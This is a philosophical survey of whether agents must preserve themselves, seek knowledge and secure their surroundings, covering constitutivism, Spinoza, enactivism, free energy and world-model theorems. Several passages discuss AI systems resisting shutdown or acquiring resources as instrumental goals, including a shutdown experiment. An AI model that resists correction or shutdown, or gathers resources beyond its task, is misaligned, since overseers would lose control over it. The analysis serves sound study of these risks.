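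Smith argues that an agent that must protect its powers is safer with ideal neighbours than with either of two more obvious protections, being powerful enough to dominate everyone else or being completely cut off from them. He thinks both of these are fragile. If things were slightly different, the agent wouldn't be the stronger party, or the others could reach it, and nothing would then stop them from interfering. Ideal neighbours would have the self-control not to interfere even if they felt like it one day.

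However, an agent can't get ideal neighbours by wanting them. If its neighbours are unreliable, it still has to decide how far to trust them and how much to protect itself, and it can't work out how to become a bit safer from a description of perfect safety. Smith briefly discusses a world in which most people don't care about morality, have little impulse control and can't change either by reasoning. He suspects that the few decent people there would have far fewer moral obligations to the rest, and could often favour one another.

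It also matters how strong the desire to keep one's powers is. In 2013, Smith called the desires to help and not interfere "dominant", meaning that they override whatever else the agent happens to want. If the bell-ringer whose stairs are about to collapse rings the bell, she would lose most of her ability to realise any later desires. So on the 2013 theory, it seems she should let go of the rope.

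By 2025 the theory was less strict. Smith now says that agents have reasons to help, reasons not to interfere, and reasons to do whatever they want, and that any of these can outweigh the others in a particular case. This is easier to believe, and it probably allows the bell-ringer to ring the bell, but she can no longer use it to work out how much she should give up to stay capable. Smith accepts that his argument leaves the weights of these reasons very vague, and suggests making them more definite through further philosophical argument and, where that is not enough, agreed social rules.

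### Missiles and neighbours

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, questions the assumption that an ideal agent will remain ideal as far as it can. Many things are good of their kind without lasting. A good missile, for example, destroys itself when it hits the target, and we would not call it a better missile if it were designed to preserve itself first. Bukoski asks why agents should be different, and suspects that Smith has chosen an account of agency that makes moral conclusions easier to derive.

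*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith on this point, though Lindeman is not convinced that Smith's project ultimately succeeds. Even a heat-seeking missile needs its sensor to keep working until it reaches the target, and something whose job never ends should stay fit for that job indefinitely. Lindeman borrows Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that one can complete, such as telling a joke, and activities that one can only stop, such as spending time with friends. Some desires can be fully realised, such as the desire to eat a peach, but many of the things people want for their own sake are never complete, such as caring for their families or being good neighbours. Lindeman concludes that the job of an agent's abilities is never complete either.

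This is a reasonable description of most people, but the bell-ringer is more like the missile. The only thing she wants can be completed, and she will complete it within the minute. Lindeman could reply that an agent's job is to realise desires *whatever they are*, and that the bell-ringer may acquire new ones. But it is hard to see why she should care now about desires she doesn't yet have. Regan similarly asked Gewirth's defenders why an agent should care about purposes it doesn't have. How long an agent's abilities need to last seems to depend on what the agent wants, and the gardener needs his for ten years.

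Lindeman's defence also gives only limited support to self-preservation. In a note, Lindeman says that an agent's abilities may bring about their own destruction, since "ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse". So an agent could be required to stay capable while it exists, but not to keep existing. Smith's latest version is similarly limited, because it says that agents must have and exercise their capacities at each moment they exist. On this reading, the argument counts against letting one's mind decay, but not clearly against dying.

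Bukoski also objects to Smith's step from an agent's later self to other people. The two differ in obvious ways, starting with the fact that other people are not the agent, and Smith would need to explain why these differences don't matter. Bukoski thinks Smith's argument is either unmotivated at this point or relies on the moral impartiality it was trying to establish.

Lindeman answers that Smith doesn't need such a general comparison, because he can point out that people depend on one another. Someone who lets the village doctor lose her sight may need a doctor later. Nobody knows whose help they will need, so an agent who wants *everyone* to keep their abilities is better protected than one who cares only about her own. But nobody knows who will harm them either. Lindeman admits that helping someone might enable that person to interfere later, and that Smith has to explain why this doesn't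 count against helping. Otherwise, the same uncertainty could be a reason to keep everyone else weak. An agent could accept Smith's argument for protecting its own powers and still see its neighbours mainly as a threat.

### Three other accounts of what agents aim at

David Velleman thinks that action aims at intelligibility, that is, at doing what makes sense to oneself. In one of his examples, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't remember where he is going or why, so he stops until he has worked it out. An agent with this aim wants knowledge, but mainly of what it is doing and why. It can get much of this by keeping to its plans and habits, which make its behaviour easier to understand, and it may never need to learn facts about the wider world such as what kills tomato plants.

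Korsgaard thinks an agent's main task is to unify itself. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics explains that, in her view, other animals respond to their impulses by instinct, while people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They need principles to answer this question, and by acting on their principles they make themselves the source of what they do. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution. She also argues that the principles must be acceptable to all rational agents, and tries to derive morality from this requirement. The threat that concerns her most is inner disunity, which securing one's surroundings does not prevent, since someone could live in perfect safety and still drift from one impulse to the next.

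In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas draws on Nietzsche to argue that human action aims at power, in the sense of meeting and overcoming resistance. Mountaineers who only wanted to reach the summit would take the cable car, and good chess players soon tire of beating beginners. An agent with this aim has a reason not to remove every obstacle from its surroundings, since it would then have nothing to overcome. It may still want some protection, just as a mountaineer checks her rope so that she won't fall but still wants the climb to be hard.

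These accounts aren't always in competition, because an activity can have more than one constitutive aim. Katsafanas thinks that agents also aim to act in ways they would still approve of if they knew more about their own motives. But the accounts can support different choices. Suppose the mountaineer's sister offers her a safe, well-paid office job in a town with no hills. She would keep her health and her savings, which ought to count in favour of the job on Smith's theory. Katsafanas would worry about the lack of resistance. For Velleman, a lot would depend on whether taking the job made sense to her, given how she sees herself.

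Some philosophers respond to such disagreements by accepting several kinds of agency, each with its own constitutive features. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics lists proposals that start from human drives, from human biology and social life, or from a modern, liberal form of agency that people happen to have inherited. Their defenders say that these features bind us because we can't simply stop being the kind of agents we are. That may be enough for ethics, which is mostly about how people should live, but it doesn't support a claim about what every agent must seek, since an agent of another kind could lack the relevant features.

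One could instead rely only on what all the accounts share, perhaps the ability to act for reasons, but many critics think this is too little to yield substantive norms. It certainly seems too little to show that an agent must keep learning or make its surroundings safer, because the bell-ringer can act for a reason without doing either. A richer account of agency would support stronger conclusions but apply to fewer agents.

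### Why be an agent?

David Enoch argues that even the correct account of agency would leave open whether we have reason to be agents. Silverstein illustrates the point with someone playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should get out. The standards of chess matter to him only if he has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, and in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) he imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. If told that nobody can be an agent without this aim, the shmagent can say that she is happy to be a shmagent and ask why she should be an agent.

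Korsgaard says that agency is "our plight", so we have no choice about being agents. Silverstein disagrees, since people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. He accepts that nobody can *decide* to stop acting without acting once more, but he compares this to leaving his office. He has to do something in the office first, such as standing up, and that doesn't mean he is trapped there.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, means something different by calling agency inescapable. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether the game was worth playing, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is itself what agents do. So if the shmagent really is arguing, she is already an agent. Ferrero allows that there could be beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency, but he doesn't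 think they could challenge anyone. If such a being made the sounds of Enoch's question, it would be like a parrot reciting it. Ferrero admits that this argument disarms the sceptic without refuting him.

Silverstein thinks an agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one, for example when considering a general anaesthetic or whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The standards of agency determine the answer, which is sometimes to stop. If all action aimed at pleasure, for instance, an agent might sometimes get more pleasure by ceasing to pursue it. But Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask what reasons for action a *non*-agent has. Nobody wakes up for a reason, because someone who is asleep can't yet act for one.

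If Silverstein is right, a standard that comes with being an agent can favor ceasing to be one. So showing that agency has a constitutive aim isn't enough to show that every agent has most reason to preserve itself. We would also have to know what the aim is and whether staying alive or awake serves it in the case at hand.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks the earlier replies concede too much because they don't clearly deny that constitutivists should worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen denies that they should. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, defends Ferrero's reply against several critics but revives the objection in another form. Leffler argues that shmagents could be sophisticated enough to have practical reasons without being agents as constitutivists define them. If so, Silverstein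 can't dismiss their question by saying that only agents have reasons.

Leffler's suggestion is more plausible the more a theory requires of agents. It is hard to imagine something that has reasons but no ability at all to respond to them, but much easier to imagine something that makes plans and weighs reasons without caring whether it will be able to do so next year. The bell-ringer seems to be like this. A constitutivist who denied that she is an agent would have to explain what she is doing when she pulls the rope.

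Smith can count her as an agent, though a less than ideal one, but then he has to explain why she should care about the ideal. Bukoski argues that Smith confuses two meanings of "ideal agent" in his answer. One is an excellent specimen of its kind, like an excellent toaster. The other is a fully rational version of oneself, whose desires, on Smith's theory, determine what one has reason to do. A fully rational agent might not want to keep its powers, even if an excellent one would.

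Lindeman tries to connect the two. On Smith's theory, a fully rational agent has to be well informed so that it doesn't form true beliefs about what is worth wanting by luck. For the same reason, it needs some protection against its own desires, which might otherwise lead it to deceive itself, so it will have the protective desires that an excellent agent has. This seems right for the desire not to deceive oneself, but it is less clear for the desire to keep one's power to get things, since a person can judge well what is worth having and be unable to get it.

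In *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, Enoch also objects to the underlying strategy. He asks why anyone should care about the function of agency, and argues that it doesn't help to be told that this is simply what "reason" means. Lindeman replies that Smith only has to explain which reasons everyone has, and needn't make people care about agency as such. Even so, a gap remains between saying that agents have a certain function and saying that each ought to perform it well. The *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* treats this gap as a serious problem for constitutivists in general, even if they can answer the shmagent objection.

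### What a prediction needs

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore the dispute about authority. We can predict that a chess program will try to checkmate its opponent if we know it is working towards checkmate, whether or not it ought to do so or has any reason to play chess. Likewise, if a machine did have a built-in aim of protecting its powers, that aim would be just as dangerous even if Enoch had shown that the machine had no good reason to care about it.

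A prediction, however, depends on what kind of thing the machine is. Ferrero can set aside beings that are indifferent to the standards of agency, because they don't take part in arguments. A forecaster still has to consider them, because they may do things that a theory about agents wouldn't predict.

The theories also differ on what counts as an agent. Smith includes human infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects, because simple desires and beliefs explain what they do. Silverstein describes Korsgaard and Velleman as thinking that acting for reasons takes more than this, and that a squirrel doesn't do it. Gallow's milk-fetching machine might therefore be an agent by Smith's standard but not by theirs.

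Showing that a machine is an agent in Smith's sense may be easy, but it is little help in predicting what the machine will do. A shark counts as an agent even if it has no desire to preserve its capacity for knowledge. Anyone who predicts that a machine will protect its powers because ideal agents do would have to show that the machine is close to Smith's ideal. Great intelligence wouldn't be enough to show this if, as Bostrom argued, it can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine that was close to the ideal would also want to help other agents and not interfere with them.

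We could predict an agent's behavior more directly from an aim it must have in order to act at all. If Velleman is right, for example, anything that counts as an agent in his sense will try to make sense of what it is doing. But we would need much more to predict that it will study how the world works or remove whatever might interrupt its plans.

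## Is an agent by nature something that preserves itself?

Living things heal their wounds, look for food and avoid predators without needing a project that requires them to stay alive. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that self-preservation is part of what makes something an agent at all, whereas Bostrom treats it as a means to an agent's ends and Smith treats it as a mark of the ideal agent. If self-preservation is part of being an agent, the bell-ringer can't want only to ring the bell, because she is also trying to stay in existence, whether or not that helps her ring it.

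### Spinoza's striving

The best-known version is by the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza, in *Ethics*, argues in the style of a geometry textbook, with numbered propositions and proofs. Part 3 contains these steps:

- Only an external cause can destroy a thing (proposition 4). A thing's definition states what the thing is, so it can't include anything that would do away with it.
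- If one thing could destroy another, the two can't belong to the same subject (proposition 5).
- So each thing strives to persist in its own being, as far as it can by its own power (proposition 6).
- This striving is the thing's essence (proposition 7).
- The striving has no time limit (proposition 8). If it had one, the thing would eventually end by itself, which proposition 4 rules out.

For Spinoza, desire is this same striving together with awareness of it. He thinks we call things good because we desire them, not the other way round.

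Part 4 of the *Ethics* derives the pursuit of knowledge from the same premise, that a thing's striving is its essence. Spinoza says the essence of reason is the mind so far as it understands clearly. So when a reasoning mind strives to preserve itself, it strives to understand, and it counts as useful only what helps it to understand (proposition 26). Nobody preserves himself for the sake of anything else (proposition 25), and Spinoza says the same of the effort to understand, so understanding isn't a tool for survival here. Knowledge also brings a kind of security, since a mind with confused ideas is more subject to outside causes.

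Spinoza's conclusions about knowledge and surroundings don't quite match what the argument from having ends was meant to show. For him, the highest knowledge is knowledge of God, whereas the gardener needs to know about fungus. He accepts that people can't survive without things outside themselves, but he thinks the most useful of these are other people who agree with them, so a reasonable person would look for allies before building a wall.

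The derivation also has a gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) explains. Even if nothing strives to destroy itself, a thing could still strive for something that is neither survival nor destruction, such as ringing a bell. One way to close the gap is to read "striving to persist" as a principle of inertia, by which a thing stays in its present state until something changes it. Spinoza took the word *conatus*, "striving", partly from Descartes's physics, where it concerned motion. But a boulder has inertia and does nothing to protect itself, while Spinoza thinks people actively change their state to know more and live with greater force.

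In *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire*, Lin finds a second, more persuasive argument in the proof of proposition 6. It starts from the claim that individual things express God's power, which would at least rule out a thing that strives for nothing. But only someone who shares Spinoza's view of God can rely on that claim.

Proposition 4 is doubtful too, because a lit candle and a time bomb seem to destroy themselves. A follower of Spinoza could deny that they are genuine things, or argue that the cause of their destruction is external. Spinoza takes the second approach to suicide. He says a man may kill himself because someone twists his sword hand round, because a tyrant orders him to, as happened to Seneca, or because hidden external causes have given him a different nature. Spinoza would have to say something similar about Joan, Regan's example of a woman who wants only to be dead. He could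 treat the bell-ringer the same way, since he regards greed and ambition as kinds of madness that fix people on a single object.

This protects the doctrine from counterexamples but makes it much less useful for prediction. If outside causes can give someone an overriding wish to ring a bell, we can't tell what she will do just by knowing that her own nature is to preserve herself.

### Things that make themselves

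Biology offers a different reason to think that agents preserve themselves. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes a definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings.

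An organism falls apart unless it keeps working, whereas Spinoza thought that a thing would last indefinitely if nothing outside destroyed it. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) call living systems "precarious" because each of their processes would break down without the others. An organism's surroundings can therefore be better or worse for it. A bacterium swims towards compounds it can digest and away from those that would inhibit its metabolism. Enactivists such as Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson see such behaviour as the simplest case in which something has a point of view from which things go well or badly.

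Self-production alone doesn't explain this behaviour, because a system could keep producing itself until conditions killed it, without ever responding to the danger. So the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added the idea of adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that take it towards the limits of survival from those that take it away from them. When it gets close to a limit, it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous change. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use this idea to define an agent as a self-maintaining system that helps to keep itself going by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Their definition doesn't require an agent to be alive.

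Anything that fits this definition must have some sensitivity to its circumstances and some way of protecting itself, but it need not keep learning. The bacterium has to detect whether conditions are improving, and it can do that in the same way all its life. It also can't protect itself by shutting out the world, because a perfectly sealed cell would starve. *Pregnant Agencies* describes a permanent tension between staying distinct from one's surroundings and producing oneself, which requires taking things in.

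An agent also may not be aiming at what its body does to maintain itself. A hunger striker's body goes on regulating its temperature and burning its reserves while he refuses to eat. He needs his body to keep working so that he can continue the protest, but that isn't why he is protesting. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. Enactivists have the opposite problem, since their account fits a bacterium better than a hunger striker.

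They answer that habits and ways of living can sustain themselves too. Kiverstein and colleagues say that an organism's norms concern more than staying alive, and that an agent can also maintain stable patterns of perceiving and moving. On this view, the hunger striker may be preserving his identity as a protester. But then self-preservation can lead to an agent's death, which is not what people usually fear when they worry that a machine will preserve itself. *Bringing Forth Within* adds that people also create new structures, and that an account of how agents maintain what they already are doesn't explain how.

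### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe self-maintenance mathematically. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature near 37°C, so anyone who stays alive will mostly have the sensations that go with those conditions. Friston measures how unusual a sensation *s* is by its "surprise" (a technical term, not the feeling), −log *p*(*s*|*m*), where *m* is the organism's model of what to expect. The less probable the sensation is under the model, the greater its surprise.

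An organism can't easily calculate surprise directly, but it can calculate a related quantity called free energy. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low too. According to the free-energy principle, organisms act so as to minimise free energy, either by changing their predictions or by changing what they sense. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

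An agent must look ahead to choose an action, so in this theory it minimises the free energy it *expects*. Seth, Millidge and colleagues explain in *Curious Inferences* that expected free energy has two kinds of components. One favours actions that should lead to the sensations the agent prefers, which the theory treats as the sensations the agent predicts. The other favours actions that should teach the agent something, measured by how much they are likely to change its beliefs. A single quantity thus seems to give an agent reasons both to stay within safe limits and to learn.

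However, the principle's generality limits what it can show. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how things move but is no guide to throwing a ball. Kiverstein and colleagues note that one can also describe swinging pendulums and Watt governors, which regulate the speed of steam engines, as minimising free energy. They distinguish these from systems that select actions by the free energy they expect those actions to produce. Only systems that select actions this way have a reason to explore, so a thing doesn't have that reason merely because it persists.

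A well-known objection to the principle is that organisms that want to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that sensations can vary very little and still be surprising. The variability of the sensations alone, *H*(*s*), is low in a dark room, but an agent minimises *H*(*s*|*m*), its average surprise given its own model. An animal that expects light, food and company will therefore find the room surprising and leave, while an animal that has evolved to live in caves will stay.

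Friston's first reply explains why most animals don't look for an empty environment. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats why animals actively explore as a separate question. On Friston's first reply, an animal well adapted to its cave could be perfectly safe there and have no reason to find out what lies beyond it.

Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that the reply has trouble explaining even why people leave the room. People in the room would get hungry, but their hunger would be perfectly predictable. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom they quote, says he could predict getting hungrier and hungrier until he died. If people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, we could explain anything they did by saying they had predicted it. Sun and Firestone compare this kind of explanation to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's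 claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond in *Controlled Optimism* that people make optimistic predictions, such as that they will be well fed, and then act to make them come true. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where an intravenous drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. The room satisfies every prediction about the body, but most people would still want to leave. One could add predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes. But these count as optimistic only because people *want* to do them, so the theory would be relying on the desires it was supposed to replace. Predictions also don't always motivate people to fulfil them. Someone who expects to drink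 too much at a party may ask friends to stop him.

Seth and colleagues reply instead that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it should explore even if this is more surprising at first. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the period is. They also doubt that people leave the room only to learn. A terminally ill patient, for example, may take an exciting trip that will not improve her long-term predictions.

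The Homeostatic Room shows that the desire for security and the desire for knowledge can support opposite choices. The room is about as safe as any place could be, and there is very little to learn in it. An agent that wanted only to stay within its limits should remain there, while one that wanted to learn should leave, even at some risk. Expected free energy adds both considerations together, but how much each counts depends on what the agent prefers, what it already knows and how far ahead it looks. If the agent has nothing left to learn, the term that rewards learning is zero.

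### A missile, a bee and a program that stops

Some things seem to pursue ends without preserving themselves, such as the missile in Bukoski's objection to Smith. Someone who thinks that agents are by nature self-preserving will probably deny that a missile is an agent. It doesn't produce or repair itself, and it doesn't care whether it hits anything, though the people who launch it do. Enactivists could say the same about most machines. In 2022, Kiverstein and colleagues thought nobody had yet worked out how to build artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals.

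This answer is consistent, but a forecaster still has to consider machines that don't produce themselves, as with the beings Ferrero sets aside. Such a machine could be very good at finding means to its ends, and resisting being turned off might be one of those means.

The worker honeybee is a harder case because she is certainly alive. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting sticks in its skin, and pulling away fatally injures her. One could answer that the colony is preserving itself, and that may be a good explanation of why bees sting. But the individual bee detects the intruder and attacks it, so if she is an agent, self-preservation isn't what makes her one.

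Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity allows a better answer, because it requires only that a system be able to regulate itself "in some circumstances". The bee maintains herself when she feeds and keeps warm, so she can be an agent even though she dies defending the hive. But then an agent can have the ability to preserve itself and not use it when its survival depends on it. A supporter of the free-energy principle could say that bees expect to sting intruders, but if bees flew away instead, we could equally say that they expected to fly away.

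Finally, a program might find the factors of a large number, print them and halt. Nothing outside interrupts it, and halting is part of what it is meant to do. A follower of Spinoza could say that the cause of its ending is still external, since a programmer wrote the instruction to halt. But the programmer also wrote the instruction to look for factors. If the programmer's instructions are external to the program, then it has no aim of its own, and no striving of its own to identify with its essence.

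### Ends from outside

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) accepts that a machine's ends come from outside it, and explains its apparent self-preservation in another way. He uses Aristotle's distinction between artefacts and natural things, which have a source of change within themselves. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and it is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. Fourie thinks AI systems, however complicated their inner workings, are like the bed because their ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them.

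An artefact can still need certain things, because of what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if a given end can't come about without it. A house needs suitable materials in a suitable arrangement, and a bed must be stable, roughly level and of a reasonable height. The bed's requirements don't follow from the nature of wood, and they apply only if someone wants a bed.

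Fourie applies the same idea to AI. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire more resources to do its task, even though no one told it to. The means an agent needs depend on its end, its environment and the length of time involved, which fits the contrast between the gardener and the bell-ringer.

But hypothetical necessity only gives us conditions of success. A house needs bricks, but a builder has to work that out and fetch them. To predict that an AI system will acquire resources, we also need to know that its training has made it able and inclined to find the necessary means. Fourie says that a trained system *may* come to do this. "Necessary" is also a strong word for many of the things on Bostrom's list. More money or computing power often makes success more likely without being required, and a system with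 several ways to do its task may not need any particular resource.

Fourie thinks that other behaviour of this kind arises by accident. He borrows Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money, and who then repays him. Each had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and some feature of the computer network might combine to produce behaviour that looks like a pursuit of power or survival, although nothing in the system's ends required it. So if a system avoids being turned off in a shutdown experiment, we can't assume that it did so because its goal required it to keep running. If the behaviour was accidental, we would also have little reason to expect it from systems with different training or in different settings.

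Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs. Some of these goals follow from what the system is for and where it operates, and no one can foresee every accidental combination. He recommends choosing the system's ends and environment so that whatever it needs to do is acceptable, and restricting its available actions. Developers might also shorten its planning horizon, which would reduce its need to acquire resources or preserve itself.

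The point about accidents is convincing, since nobody can test a complex system in every situation it will meet. But Fourie's own account suggests that developers could sometimes eliminate a goal that arises from hypothetical necessity. If a system needs resources only because it has a long task in a place where they are scarce, giving it a short task, or everything it needs at the start, would remove the necessity. However, many of the tasks people want AI systems to do are long and take place in surroundings that the developers don't control.

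## Does acting well require knowing how causes work?

A gardener who has noticed that wet grass goes with rain can use either one to predict the other. If he wakes up to a wet lawn, he can guess that it rained in the night. But he can't tell from the correlation whether wetting the lawn would bring rain. The correlation would be the same whether rain wetted grass or wet grass attracted rain, and someone who wants rain needs to know which is true.

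Researchers follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in writing do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. Rain is likely if we observe that the grass is wet, but no more likely than usual if we wet the grass ourselves, written do(grass = wet). We can use a causal model to answer questions about both observing and setting a variable, but we can use a record of correlations only for questions about observing it.

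One step in the argument from having ends was that choosing means requires knowledge of causal regularities. The bell-ringer needs to know only that pulling the rope works better than leaving it alone. Several mathematical results seem to show that an agent needs to know much more, and people sometimes cite them as proof that any successful agent must have a model of its world.

### Regulators as models

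An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as better the less the outcome varies. For example, a regulator might switch a greenhouse heater on or off in weather that is either cold or hot. If it sometimes heated the greenhouse in cold weather and sometimes didn't, the temperature would vary more than it had to. So the best regulator produces the same outcome every time the weather is cold. If several responses would produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. The result is a fixed rule, such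 as heating when it is cold and not when it is hot. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because it matches a response to each state.

That is a model only in a very weak sense. Critics point out that the rule could prescribe the same response in every state. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that it never needed heating, "leave the heater off" would count as a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people still dispute whether the 1970 paper shows what its title claims.

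John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, tries to repair the result by adding what he calls an information bottleneck. The regulator has to store information about the system in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces. Suppose a gardener hears tonight's forecast but won't find out until tomorrow whether he has to look after the tomatoes, the roses or the pond, and he can keep only a short note. If he only ever had to look after the tomatoes, he could just write "cover them". Because he could face any of the three tasks, he should write down how likely each kind of weather is. With enough possible tasks, the smallest memory that allows the best choice in all of them has to contain the probabilities of the system's states.

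Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. Roughly, a controller can cancel a lasting disturbance completely, and still do so when the machine's properties change slightly, only if it contains something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. A car's cruise control can hold its speed on a long, steady hill by keeping a running total of its speed errors and adding power in proportion to that total. The total settles at the level that cancels the pull of the hill. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, a controller needs a part that can oscillate with the same period.

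Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that both results define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that don't use one. The cruise control seems to be a good example, because its running total matches this hill but nobody could use it to predict what would happen on ice.

Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, respond that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can *interpret* it as having beliefs about its environment. This keeps part of the slogan, but the observer now supplies the model. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every system can be described as pursuing some goal based on some beliefs,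 although the description may be trivial. So the fact that an agent can be described this way doesn't show that it knows anything. To show that, we need a result in which the model has to be right about the world.

### Coping when the world changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its surroundings change. The surroundings consist of variables that influence one another, some of which the agent may be unable to see. The agent makes one decision and gets a score, its utility, which depends on the decision and some of the variables. Its *regret* is the highest expected utility available minus the expected utility of its decision.

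The agent has to keep its regret below some limit δ after each of a very large set of changes. A change can fix a variable at a particular value, or transform it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as turning every "yes" into "no". Random mixtures of such changes also count. The agent is told which change has happened but cannot practise under the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt also make two assumptions about the task. The agent's decision must not influence the variables that affect its utility, and no single decision rule can be best in all surroundings. For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, someone who knew the utility function and how the agent would choose after each change could work out the causal relations among all the variables that bear on its utility, even hidden ones. If the agent always chooses optimally, this reconstruction is exact. If its regret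 is small, the errors in the estimated probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

The proof is easiest to follow with two yes-or-no variables: whether the sprinkler has been running and whether the grass is wet. Suppose a gardener must choose between boots and shoes before he can see the lawn. He scores 1 for wearing boots on wet grass or shoes on dry grass, and 0 otherwise, so he should wear boots whenever the grass is more likely to be wet than dry. An observer wants to know *p*, the probability that the grass will be wet if someone turns the sprinkler on.

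The observer tells the gardener about a lottery. With probability *q*, someone turned the sprinkler on and changed nothing else; otherwise, someone dried the grass. The grass is therefore wet with probability *qp*. The gardener wears boots when *q* is 1 and shoes when *q* is 0, so he must switch somewhere in between. If he always makes the best choice, he switches where *qp* = ½. If the observer finds that he switches at about *q* = 0.556, then *p* must be about 0.9.

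The observer then repeats the test with the sprinkler forced off. This time the gardener would normally choose shoes, so the other outcome of the lottery must be that someone soaked the grass. Suppose this test gives a 0.3 chance of wet grass. Turning on the sprinkler raises that chance to 0.9, so the sprinkler is a cause of wet grass. These models don't allow causal loops, so wet grass can't also cause the sprinkler to run. In a larger network, the method starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

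Now suppose the gardener is slightly careless, with a regret of up to 0.05. He could switch anywhere between about *q* = 0.53 and *q* = 0.58, so the observer's estimate of *p* could be anything from about 0.86 to 0.95. If the sprinkler raised the chance of wet grass only from 0.30 to 0.32, the observer might not detect its effect. Richens and Everitt accept that the observer can miss weak causal links in this way.

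A gardener who knew only correlations would do badly in such tests. He might have noticed that the grass tends to be wet when his neighbour carries an umbrella. If someone handed the neighbour an umbrella on a dry day, the gardener would put on his boots unnecessarily. The correlation works well for him as long as nobody interferes with the umbrella. He needs to know about causes because the theorem requires him to cope with interference.

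The theorem assumes that the gardener can choose well after every possible change to every relevant variable, which few real agents could do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes must still have some, but less, causal knowledge, though they don't prove how much. Their assumptions also exclude most problems of control. The theorem applies to the gardener's choice of boots, because the boots don't affect whether the grass is wet, but not to his watering, which does. They expect the result to extend to problems of control too.

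They also prove a converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for *any* utility function defined over the same variables, without new data. So a system that learns a causal model while training for one purpose has knowledge that would be useful for many others.

### Reaching many goals

The second theorem covers agents whose actions change the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by simply responding to what they sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply in *General agents contain world models* that this can't be true of agents that are good at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks.

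The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another, and a world model here is a list of those probabilities. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of simple goals, or choices between sequences, such as mending a machine or fetching an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

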